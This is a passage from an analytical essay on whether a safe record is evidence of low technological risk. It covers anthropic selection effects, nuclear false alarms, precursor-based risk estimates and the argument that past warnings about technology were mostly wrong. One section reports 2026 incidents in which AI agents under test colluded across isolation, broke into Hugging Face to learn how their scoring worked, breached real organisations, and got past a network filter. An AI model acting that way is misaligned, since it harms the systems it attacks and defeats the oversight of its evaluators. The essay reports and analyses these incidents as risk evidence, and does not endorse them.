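The middle row contains the anthropic shadow. Given that we survived, we should expect a history with few eruptions even if eruptions are common, so such a history slightly favours the higher rate. But survival itself favours the lower rate far more strongly. The combined ratio of 72 to 1 is the same as for a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses, where nobody's life depended on the result. Thomas compares the mistake of ignoring the evidence from survival to base-rate neglect, such as interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

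He says the same about eruptions that would certainly kill everyone. A coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row may still have some chance of landing heads, but the tosses are very good evidence that the chance is small.

Thomas uses a thought experiment to argue that the observer's position makes no difference. Jill lives on Mars, where the Earth's volcanoes can't harm her. She could have seen humanity die out, so selection does not distort her evidence. If she learns the Earth's whole history, she should conclude that the true rate of eruptions is close to the observed one. Jack lives on Earth and can know the same history. The main thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, which seems irrelevant to the rate of eruptions, so he should agree with her.

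Looking only for survivors misleads a researcher. Thomas describes a man who finds ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them had a fatal heart attack in their first hundred years. This isn't evidence that the diet is healthy, because he would have found some centenarians whether or not it was. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would have been good evidence. The two sides disagree about which sample our planet resembles.

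### The firing squad

Philosophers have long discussed a similar question about a prisoner who faces a firing squad. A dozen expert marksmen fire, and all miss. Either they meant to miss, or they meant to kill her and she was saved by an accident with odds of, say, one in a million. Can she treat her survival as evidence that they meant to miss?

The philosopher Elliott Sober held that such cases involve a selection effect, because the prisoner could not have observed her own death. *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) argues that his view would force people to reject obviously correct inferences, and that it comes from confusion about which facts to treat as background. If the prisoner takes "I am alive after the shots" as given before she compares the two explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1:1. If she starts from what she knew when the marksmen raised their rifles, her survival is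 new evidence and the ratio is a million to one. A reporter watching from the wall would get the second answer, and it would be odd if the prisoner had to disagree with him when they know the same facts.

The selection view would also lead her to make bad decisions. Suppose half of all squads mean to miss, and the prisoner has to face a second volley. She can keep her squad or have a new one drawn at random. If her survival is no evidence about the first squad, she has no reason to keep it. But about half of the prisoners who plan to keep their squad will survive both volleys, compared with a quarter of those who plan to switch.

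The comparison with humanity is imperfect because the prisoner was alive before the shots and could have wondered whether she would survive. Most people alive today were born after the first nuclear weapons, and would never have existed if an earlier technology had ended humanity. They couldn't have wondered beforehand whether humanity would survive, so they need some view about what their own existence is evidence for.

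Under the self-indication assumption, a person's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. This gives the ordinary answer for the five technologies, because people are 32 times as likely to be around afterwards if the technologies were harmless. Thomas would rather not rely on any such rule. He thinks that in normal situations we should match our expectations to the known chances, as when we give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. It would be strange if we first needed a theory about how many people the toss might bring into existence. He expects this part of his argument to be controversial.

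The selection view is stronger if the universe contains a huge number of inhabited planets that all build the same five technologies. Then some planets will survive even if the technologies are dangerous, so people with clean records exist whether the technologies are dangerous or safe. If we reason as though we were drawn at random from everyone who lives just after the fifth technology, the likelihood ratio is 1:1.

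But there is no obvious reason to leave out the people who lived earlier. Suppose we count everyone from before the first technology onwards, and each surviving planet has the same population at each of the six stages. If the technologies are harmless, one person in 6 lives after the fifth technology. If they are dangerous, and each one wipes out half the remaining planets, one person in 63 does. The likelihood ratio is then 10.5 to 1 in favour of harmless. So even with many planets, the strong selection view depends on counting only a narrow group of people, which is the reference class problem again, applied to observers instead of technologies.

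### The date of the Earth's formation

Some researchers have tried to estimate natural risks without relying on our survival as evidence. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) thought that nearly 4 billion years of life on Earth didn't rule out disasters that sterilise a typical region of space every 10,000 years, because we might live in a lucky region. They therefore looked for evidence that would not have disappeared along with us. For instance, no other planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole, and astronomers can see very old stars.

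This evidence doesn't help with vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere before it reached them. To limit the rate of vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the fact that the Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If $\tau$ is the average time until a region is destroyed, the chance that it lasts for a time $t$ is

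$$e^{-t/\tau}$$

When $\tau$ is short, few regions survive long enough for people to appear on planets that formed late, so almost all observers should live on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom used a model of when habitable planets form to calculate that if $\tau$ were below 1.1 billion years, fewer than one observer in 1,000 would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters happen at most about once in a billion years.

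Besides the model of planet formation, the method assumes that disasters happen at a roughly constant rate and that each could stop a planet from forming as well as destroy it later. Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, pointed out that most of the disasters under discussion cannot stop a planet from forming. An asteroid cannot hit a planet that does not exist yet, and a black hole that passed through the region earlier would probably be long gone. If planets face a constant risk only after they form, early and late ones are equally likely to survive their first 4.6 billion years, so we cannot infer the risk from when Earth formed. Similarly, if all drivers face the same yearly risk from the day they pass their test, we cannot infer that risk from the date on a survivor's licence.

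In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent and others for spotting loopholes, and they relied on the formation date only for vacuum decay. Kent's objection is much weaker there, because vacuum decay would also prevent planets from forming later in the region.

They then used their result to put the risk from particle accelerators below one in a trillion a year, because natural collisions should trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Kent replied that on cautious assumptions natural collisions might trigger one only 10 times as often, and that even a risk of one in a trillion is not obviously acceptable when everyone alive and all future generations are at stake. Still, this is a rare case where a natural record bears directly on a technology, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years.

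Thomas thinks we don't need to use the formation date. If survival is evidence, we can use the whole 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay here, which gives an average wait of at least 4.5 billion years at the 95% level. Tegmark and Bostrom's method gives 2.5 billion at the same level.

### A limit on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated an upper limit on the risk of human extinction from all natural causes, including unknown ones. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so they considered a risk that high practically ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, so they had less confidence in this lower limit. Counting from the origin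 of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, reduces the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

These limits hold today only if natural risks are no higher now than they were on average for our ancestors. The limits could also be too low if our ancestors needed a long time to become capable of studying their past, because then nobody could have observed a short record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this possibility with several models and found that it usually makes little difference. Suppose a species takes a million years on average to produce observers, but can do so by chance at any time, and typically lasts only 1,000 years. The few species that produce observers will then do so unusually fast, within about 1,000 years, so their observers will see a short history. A history of 200,000 years is therefore evidence against a high risk, even if we take our own existence as given. When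 a single chance step produces observers, correcting for this effect changes the limits by less than a factor of two, however rare the step is.

The exception is a model in which becoming an observer always takes the same amount of time. If that time is about 200,000 years, every observer sees at least that much history and can learn almost nothing from it. The strong selection view of the five technologies is similar, because it includes only people who live after the fifth. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found a fixed time implausible. Some African communities were making artwork and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before this became widespread in Europe and western Asia, which suggests the timing could have been quite different.

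Thomas argues that none of these corrections is needed, because the existence of observers after 200,000 years is itself evidence of a low risk. When he includes this evidence, he gets the original limits again. The estimate of natural risk therefore stays low on his view, and it also stays low, with small changes, on most versions of the selection view that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried.

We can learn little from it about new technology, though, because for almost all of those 200,000 years there were no nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or computers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their limits only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and Tegmark and Bostrom likewise exclude disasters that are possible only with certain technologies.

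The limits on natural risk can still help when modern conditions make an old danger worse. Suppose someone claims that natural diseases now have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, that person must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the tightest limit is right. We can then ask whether air travel could have raised the risk that much.

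### Disasters that leave witnesses

Even on the selection view, only disasters that could kill everyone are hidden from us. The formula from Ćirković and colleagues shows how quickly the effect fades as survival becomes more likely. For a disaster with a 50% chance of happening, it gives:

| Chance that people survive the disaster | Factor by which survivors underestimate its frequency |
|---|---|
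| 1% | 50.5 |
| 10% | 5.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.06 |
| 99% | 1.005 |

A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people to write about it. Steinhardt could therefore count past wars, famines and epidemics, and he could also have counted industrial accidents of the same size if any had occurred. Their absence is evidence about technology. Near misses are evidence too, because everyone survives to report them.

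This evidence can bear even on extinction. Suppose each dangerous technology in the earlier example had a 50% chance of killing everyone, a 25% chance of causing a terrible disaster with survivors, and a 25% chance of doing no harm. People who take their own survival as given should still expect a 50% chance that each dangerous technology caused a visible disaster. If they find no such disaster among five technologies, the likelihood ratio is 32 to 1 in favour of the technologies being harmless. This is the same as in the ordinary calculation, even though they have not counted their survival as evidence.

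The result depends on dangerous technologies sometimes causing harm short of extinction. Wars and epidemics vary in size, and we can reasonably expect the same of most industrial accidents. But if a technology would show no sign of danger until it killed everyone, the absence of smaller disasters would be no evidence that it was safe.

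## How close did past technologies come to catastrophe?

A technology may have caused no catastrophe because it was never dangerous, because people kept it under control, or because they were lucky. Similarly, a driver who has never crashed may only drive to the shops, may cross icy mountain passes with great skill, or may run red lights when no other cars are coming. An insurer can't tell these drivers apart by their claims histories, which are identical. The recording box in a young driver's car helps because it logs hard braking, which is far more common than crashing. For technology, the closest equivalent to hard braking is a near miss, an event that could have led to catastrophe but was stopped by a safeguard, a person or luck.

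### Three false alarms

Computing's near misses mostly involve nuclear weapons, and the two technologies developed together. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos used IBM punched-card machines to work out how explosives could compress a ball of plutonium. The first big job run on ENIAC, one of the earliest electronic computers, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Both superpowers later used computers to watch for missile attacks, and at least three times the computers showed an attack that wasn't happening.

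On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a massive Soviet strike. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without the president aboard. Within minutes of the warning, officers had checked the raw satellite data and the radars and found no missiles. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* attributes the alarm to a training tape loaded into the wrong computer. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the tape story a distortion. NORAD staff were testing their computers with software that simulated an attack, and its output "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". NORAD could not later reproduce the transfer.

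A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980). NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command's displays showed 2 missiles and then 200, and its bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The command posts soon concluded that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different things. According to a declassified record from the National Security Archive, two displays had already shown 2,020 and 9,000 missiles on 28 May, but too briefly for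 anyone to act.

The best-known alarm came one night in September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov was an officer on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). The satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov doubted the report mainly because he expected a real attack to begin with a barrage, according to Physics Today. Ground radar also showed nothing, and he told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites had picked up sunlight glinting off clouds, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*.

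That title is probably an overstatement. Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so the Soviet Union would most likely have waited for nuclear explosions on its soil before launching. At least three levels of command above Petrov would also have assessed the alarm. He could not know what they would decide, and he deserves the credit he gets for insisting that the computer was wrong. But nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack, and a war may have been much less likely than the popular version suggests.

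### How near is a near miss?

Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States anywhere close to nuclear war. The machines had failed, the people had judged the data correctly, and starting a bomber's engines is a long way from sending it to Moscow. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that there might well be more false alerts but that "human safeguards" would stop anything irretrievable. The senators' own figures support him, because they show how rarely an alarm got far:

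| Response in the US warning system | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|
| Routine conference about sensor data | 3,703 |
| Conference about a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference, with more senior commanders | 4 |
| Missile attack conference, with the president | 0 |

According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought that officials took too much comfort from this. A false alarm could have gone worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. An overlap with a test is easy to imagine, since Soviet forces had fired missiles in training less than three months before the chip failed, and that launch had prompted one of the four threat assessment conferences.

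A crisis would also have weakened the safeguard that worked in 1979 and 1980, which was checking one kind of sensor against another. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about Soviet intentions. Any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis the intelligence would already have pointed to war, so a single faulty sensor might have been enough to trigger that warning.

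It is hard to establish even how far up the chain of command a false alarm went. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, once got a call at three in the morning saying that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour, and he was a minute from calling the president when another call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

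NORAD changed the format of its test messages. In 1981 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, judged that the repairs should prevent both kinds of error from recurring, but in 1985 it found that the false events had continued.

### Whose record do the alarms belong to?

If the chip had started a war in 1980, whether computer science caused it would depend on the test for causation. One common test is whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause. By that test, the war would have had many causes, including the chip, the message format, the bombs and whoever gave the order to launch, so it would count against both computing and nuclear weapons. A stricter test counts only the technology that killed people, so the war would count against nuclear weapons but not against computing, even though a chip had started it.

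Somebody who argues from the record and prefers the stricter test has to apply it to AI as well. In most of the scenarios that people fear, an AI system kills with something else, such as a virus. If a nuclear war triggered by a computer counts as a nuclear catastrophe, then an epidemic designed by an AI system counts as a biological one. The conclusion that AI will not cause an existential catastrophe could then be true even if AI killed everybody. A useful conclusion therefore requires the broader test, under which computing's record includes the false alarms but still no existential catastrophe.

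The broader test also works in computing's favour. The satellites and radars that showed the American alarms to be false were connected to computers, and a superpower with no warning system might have been quicker to panic. A fault in a missile warning system is also weak evidence about the danger of unrelated software, such as payroll programs. The alarms are most informative about computers whose output could lead people to use weapons of mass destruction, a much smaller class than computing as a whole, with a considerably worse record. Whether a given AI system belongs in that class depends partly on what people connect it to.

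### From near misses to a number

The cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but Hellman thinks the coin teetered on its edge during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If so, the crisis is evidence about the risk of war that a count of tails leaves out.

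To use this information, engineers count precursors, the events that could begin a chain leading to disaster, and multiply their rate by the chance that one of them escalates. Suppose we count the three false alarms as the precursors in about 45 years of Cold War, and assume that each had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war:

$$\frac{3}{45} \times 0.01 \approx 0.0007$$

That is about 0.07% a year, or roughly 3% over 50 years. Only the first factor comes from the record of alarms. The 1% chance of escalation is an assumption, and if it were 10%, the risk would be 0.7% a year. The record can't determine that chance because none of the three alarms escalated, so we are again estimating a probability from a record of zero. The rule of succession gives the next alarm a 1 in 5 chance of escalating, which makes the annual risk 1.3%. The Jeffreys prior gives a 1 in 8 chance and an annual risk of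 0.8%.

The method works better when a catastrophe requires several events in sequence and some of them have happened before. Until July 2000, no passenger had died in a Concorde crash. Then a Concorde hit debris on a runway and burst a tyre, which ruptured a fuel tank and led to a fire that brought the aircraft down. Hellman points out that Concorde's tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of those on slower airliners, and that more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Engineers therefore had plenty of data on the early events, and could have estimated the probability of the later ones from fuel leaks and fires on other aircraft.

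Even the people involved in the Cuban missile crisis disagreed about how dangerous it was. Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100, and another adviser thought there was no real risk. None of them knew during the crisis that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. The torpedoes became public knowledge only about forty years later. A list of near misses drawn up in 1970 would therefore have understated the danger, and today's lists may have similar gaps.

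Barrett and colleagues modelled inadvertent nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches nuclear weapons in response. They combined American false-alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 with estimates of how often crises occur, how long leaders have to decide and how likely they are to launch. They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range. In their preprint, the median risk is 0.9% a year, the mean is 2%, and 90% of the results lie between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%.

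The top of that range is 350 times the bottom, partly because it is hard to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one occasion on which a leader had explicitly considered launching in response to a false alarm, when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. For steps that had never failed, they used a uniform prior. After one safe case, this gives an average chance of one in three that the next leader who considers launching will do so. They acknowledged that such inputs were probably too high, but thought the model might still understate the total because it left out other routes to war.

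Other estimates are broadly similar, though for somewhat different events. Hellman puts the risk of a major nuclear war from any cause at about 1% a year, give or take a factor of three. He rules out 10% because deterrence had already lasted 66 years, and 0.1% because at that rate the world could expect to survive about fifteen crises as bad as the Cuban one before a war became likely. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, combined history, expert opinion and forecasts to estimate the risk of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year. Like computing's 80 safe years, 66 years without a nuclear war are only weak evidence against estimates this low.

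These are all estimates of the chance of nuclear war, which might not be an existential catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues think it could bring down civilisation and possibly lead to extinction. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than 5 billion people could starve after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, mostly because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Even then, billions would survive, and other researchers expect less soot to reach the upper atmosphere. The philosopher Toby Ord, who takes the danger very seriously, put the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000. If only one such war in a hundred were existential, the median estimate of 0.9% a year for war would imply 0.009% a year for existential catastrophe. A defender of the record can therefore accept that the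 false alarms were dangerous and still deny that computing has ever come close to ending humanity.

### Dangers that people removed

A dangerous technology can have no catastrophes on record because they were narrowly avoided or because somebody dealt with the danger early. In the second case, it may be hard to tell afterward whether the danger was real.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are the clearest case of a real danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone losses over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production had kept growing every year, and found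 that about two-thirds of the ozone would be gone by 2065.

The world avoided an ozone catastrophe partly through good management and partly through luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, noted in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine, atom for atom. If manufacturers had happened to choose bromine compounds, an ozone hole would have formed everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anybody knew to look for one. He concluded that mankind had been "extremely lucky".

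The precautions taken with recombinant DNA now look stricter than necessary. In 1974 Paul Berg, James Watson and other biologists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, an appeal Watson came to regret. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with containment to match the estimated risk. A few years later, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health tested one of the fears by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria. Live bacteria with a single copy of that DNA did not infect mice. Officials relaxed the rules from the end of the 1970s, and in 2008 Berg wrote that, as far as anyone knew, no recombinant DNA experiment had harmed public health.

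The years after the rules were relaxed are better evidence of safety than the years before. A safe record under strict containment could mean that the organisms were harmless or that the containment worked. If people relax containment and still nothing goes wrong, containment becomes a much less plausible explanation for the safe record.

The year 2000 repairs allow a comparison between people who took precautions and people who didn't. Many old programs stored the year as two digits and would have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of this was wasted, because countries and small businesses that had done little came through about as well. His argument is strong, but those countries often relied less on old software and could buy products that had already been fixed.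 Faults that people missed did cause some errors. In Sheffield, a hospital computer got the ages of pregnant women wrong, and 154 of them received incorrect results from a test for Down's syndrome.

Someone who defends the inference from past safety can argue that the record of past technologies includes how people responded to their dangers: they noticed problems, held meetings, signed treaties and rewrote software. A forecast of the damage from a new technology that ignores such responses will probably be too high, like a 1974 forecast of ozone loss that didn't allow for a treaty. If societies respond to AI about as well as they responded to earlier dangers, a low estimate of its risk based on the record already accounts for that response.

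The critic answers that the estimate then holds only while people keep responding, so nobody can use it as a reason to stop. The corrections also required time and survivable mistakes. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal agreement. That delay was tolerable because the ozone layer was thinning gradually and could recover. NORAD could look for its faulty chip because people had survived the first failure. It found the chip by running the system in the same configuration until the failure recurred three days later, which sent the bomber crews back to their aircraft.

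### AI agents outside their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI identified the source a week later.

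At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites. The reported harm was to computer systems and the people who relied on them, and was far from existential.

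People who were already optimistic could see this as another case like the ozone layer and the Y2K bug. The danger became apparent early, as Hanania expects dangers to, and the companies responded. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and in September it paused training and tool use for its most capable models. Mark Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns, and implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

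Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew a different lesson about the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Critics of the record can add that the repairs did not last long. On 20 September, after the August pause, another OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot.

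The incidents provide a fair amount of evidence about the first factor in the precursor calculation, how often precursors occur, but almost none about the second, the chance that one escalates to an existential catastrophe. Four organisations suffered break-ins between April and July, compared with three false alarms in 45 years, although one could also count the Hugging Face attack as 700 precursors because of the number of agents involved. Nobody has a good way to estimate the chance of escalation, and for these incidents it may have been close to zero. That chance could also change. Better safeguards should make break-ins rarer, but more capable agents could do more damage in each one, so a fall in the number of incidents would not by itself show that the risk was falling.

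## Were past warnings about technology usually wrong?

The break-ins of 2026 gave people new reasons to warn about AI. Those who discount such warnings can reply with the warning argument, which relies on the claim that past warnings about technology were mostly wrong. Most people who use the argument support that claim with a list of examples.

### Two statements from June 2023

Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version of this argument in an essay that his venture capital firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has sparked a "moral panic", a social contagion that convinces people the technology will destroy the world or society. He cited the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper warnings about technology, as evidence.

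Andreessen also accepted that many technologies have had bad results and that a panic doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about, though people who repeat the argument tend to leave this out. He objected that a panic inflates a legitimate concern until people find it harder to deal with serious problems. He was more sweeping about jobs, writing that people have feared mass unemployment from machines for hundreds of years, most recently over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, "and yet, it never happens".

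Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar case on 22 June at a public debate in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued for it. LeCun said that Socrates had opposed writing because he thought people would lose their memory, and that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press for fear of losing control of its dogma. Bengio argued that AI was unprecedented because it might design and produce improved copies of itself. LeCun answered that people had made "that very argument" about computers fifty years earlier. He too cited the Pessimists Archive, along with an old belief that passengers would not be able to breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour.

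Mueller still uses the argument in a 2026 essay, and Westenberg, in *Everything is (going to be) awesome*, applies it to forecasts that AI will wreck the economy, claiming that pessimists have "the best narratives and the worst track record". The argument is most convincing about jobs, because people have given much the same warning many times. Economists can also explain why those warnings kept proving wrong. Machines make goods cheaper, so people have money left to spend on other things, and that spending creates work. Nobody has a comparable series of cases for warnings of extinction, or a comparable explanation of why they would be wrong.

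### What a constant alarm is worth

Even if some past warnings were right, a new warning is weak evidence of danger if people fear new technologies whether or not they are dangerous. Suppose people warn about 90% of harmless technologies and 95% of dangerous ones (invented figures). The likelihood ratio is then 95/90, or about 1.06. If a new technology had a 5% chance of being dangerous before the warning, the warning raises that chance to only 5.3%.

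This seems right, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. If a car alarm goes off every time a lorry passes, the neighbours are right not to call the police, but they can't conclude that nobody is stealing the car. An uninformative warning doesn't change the probability of danger. A warning would lower that probability only if people warned more often about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones. So even in this form, the argument removes only one reason for thinking AI dangerous, which is that people are worried about it. People can still examine the reasons given for a warning.

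The same reasoning applies to complaints about the young. People quote an ancient complaint about bad manners, usually attributed to Plato and often invented, to show that today's complaints are baseless. If older people always see the young this way, their complaints are not evidence for or against decline. To find out, someone would have to measure how the young behave.

### How people choose the examples

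One critic called the reasoning of Andreessen and LeCun the "argument from overestimation" and objected that its examples (fire, writing, printing, trains and computers) are a biased sample, because all of them are still in use. When a technology's critics are right, people often abandon it and then forget that they once feared it. Critics who said airships were too dangerous for mass transport were right, for example, so airships never appear among the examples. The examples therefore show only that people overestimate the risks of technologies that turn out to be safe, which is close to true by definition. Applying that to AI would require already knowing that AI is safe.

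LeCun gave another missing example in an interview recorded before the debate and published by The Hub (2023). He said that people in the 1950s had thought seriously about nuclear-powered cars and rockets, but gave up because it was too dangerous to have nuclear energy "going around everywhere". He meant this to be reassuring, since it shows that people drop technologies they can't make safe. But it is also an example of people being right to worry, and a list of technologies in daily use would omit it because the cars and rockets were abandoned.

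The Pessimists Archive is a similarly bad sample of past warnings. An admiring Daily Maverick article, *We’re not all going to die*, describes the site's articles as all "amusing in hindsight". British factory inspectors reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and doctors warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s. Both warnings proved correct, so a collection of amusing ones would leave them out. A collection of only cases like these would make warnings seem nearly always right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, which has a chapter on lead in petrol, consists mostly of cases in which people ignored a warning and later regretted it.

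Some of the past warnings that people list to reassure others about new technology were correct. The Church feared that printing would weaken its control of doctrine, and it did so during the Reformation, within a century of Gutenberg's press. People disagree about whether this was a harm.

None of this shows that most warnings were right. Finding out would require a sample of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out.

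### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

No such sample seems to exist, but *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review by Hansen and Tickner, is useful because it covers alleged false alarms. The first volume of *Late lessons*, published in 2001, contained only ignored warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. The European Environment Agency later acknowledged this as a gap. To fill it, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. Most came from a handful of works, several of them attacks on health and environmental scares.

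They counted a case as a false alarm if it met two conditions. A regulator had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Adding up the cases in their published list gives these totals:

| How Hansen and Tickner classified the case | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 |
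| People raised an alarm, but no regulator acted | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would create or increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The real risks that had been dismissed as overblown include the destruction of the ozone layer, mercury in fish and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. The four false alarms were a US vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, long delays in approving food irradiation, and a 1971 plan to plant extra maize in case disease damaged the crop. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases have much to do with new technology.

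The reviewers found only four false alarms, which is striking because the sample came largely from people who were looking for them. But that number depends a good deal on the definition, which excludes alarms that didn't lead to regulation. It leaves out the fears that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism and that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. Such cases should count when we assess the warning argument. If we include all 11 unregulated alarms and assume that all 32 unsettled ones will prove baseless, the number of failed warnings rises from 4 to 47, or from 5% of the cases to 53%. Even on that generous assumption, the reviewers found some real hazard in the other 41.

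A real risk may also have been smaller than people feared. Hansen and Tickner classified acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged certain sensitive forests, mainly on high ground. But the US government programme they relied on had found no known damage to most forests. Andreessen could accept their classification and still cite acid rain as an example of the inflated concerns he describes.

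We also can't infer from the review what share of all warnings come true. Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators act slowly and try hard to avoid unnecessary rules. If so, the warnings that led to regulation were probably better founded than most. They also accept that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they openly favour precaution. Still, their work undermines the assumption that warnings described as false alarms were in fact false, since nearly a third of the alleged false alarms were real risks.

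The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can be reasonable. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918, and every earlier new strain had caused a major epidemic. The government vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong even with hindsight, given what scientists knew at the time. The experts' forecast was wrong even though it rested partly on a record with no exceptions.

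### A panic over coffee

In 2024 Scott Alexander tried to explain why people find it convincing to argue that a new technology is safe because past warnings were wrong. He had come across a version with only one example: people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too. Taken literally, this argument fails, so he looked for a better one that the people using it might have in mind.

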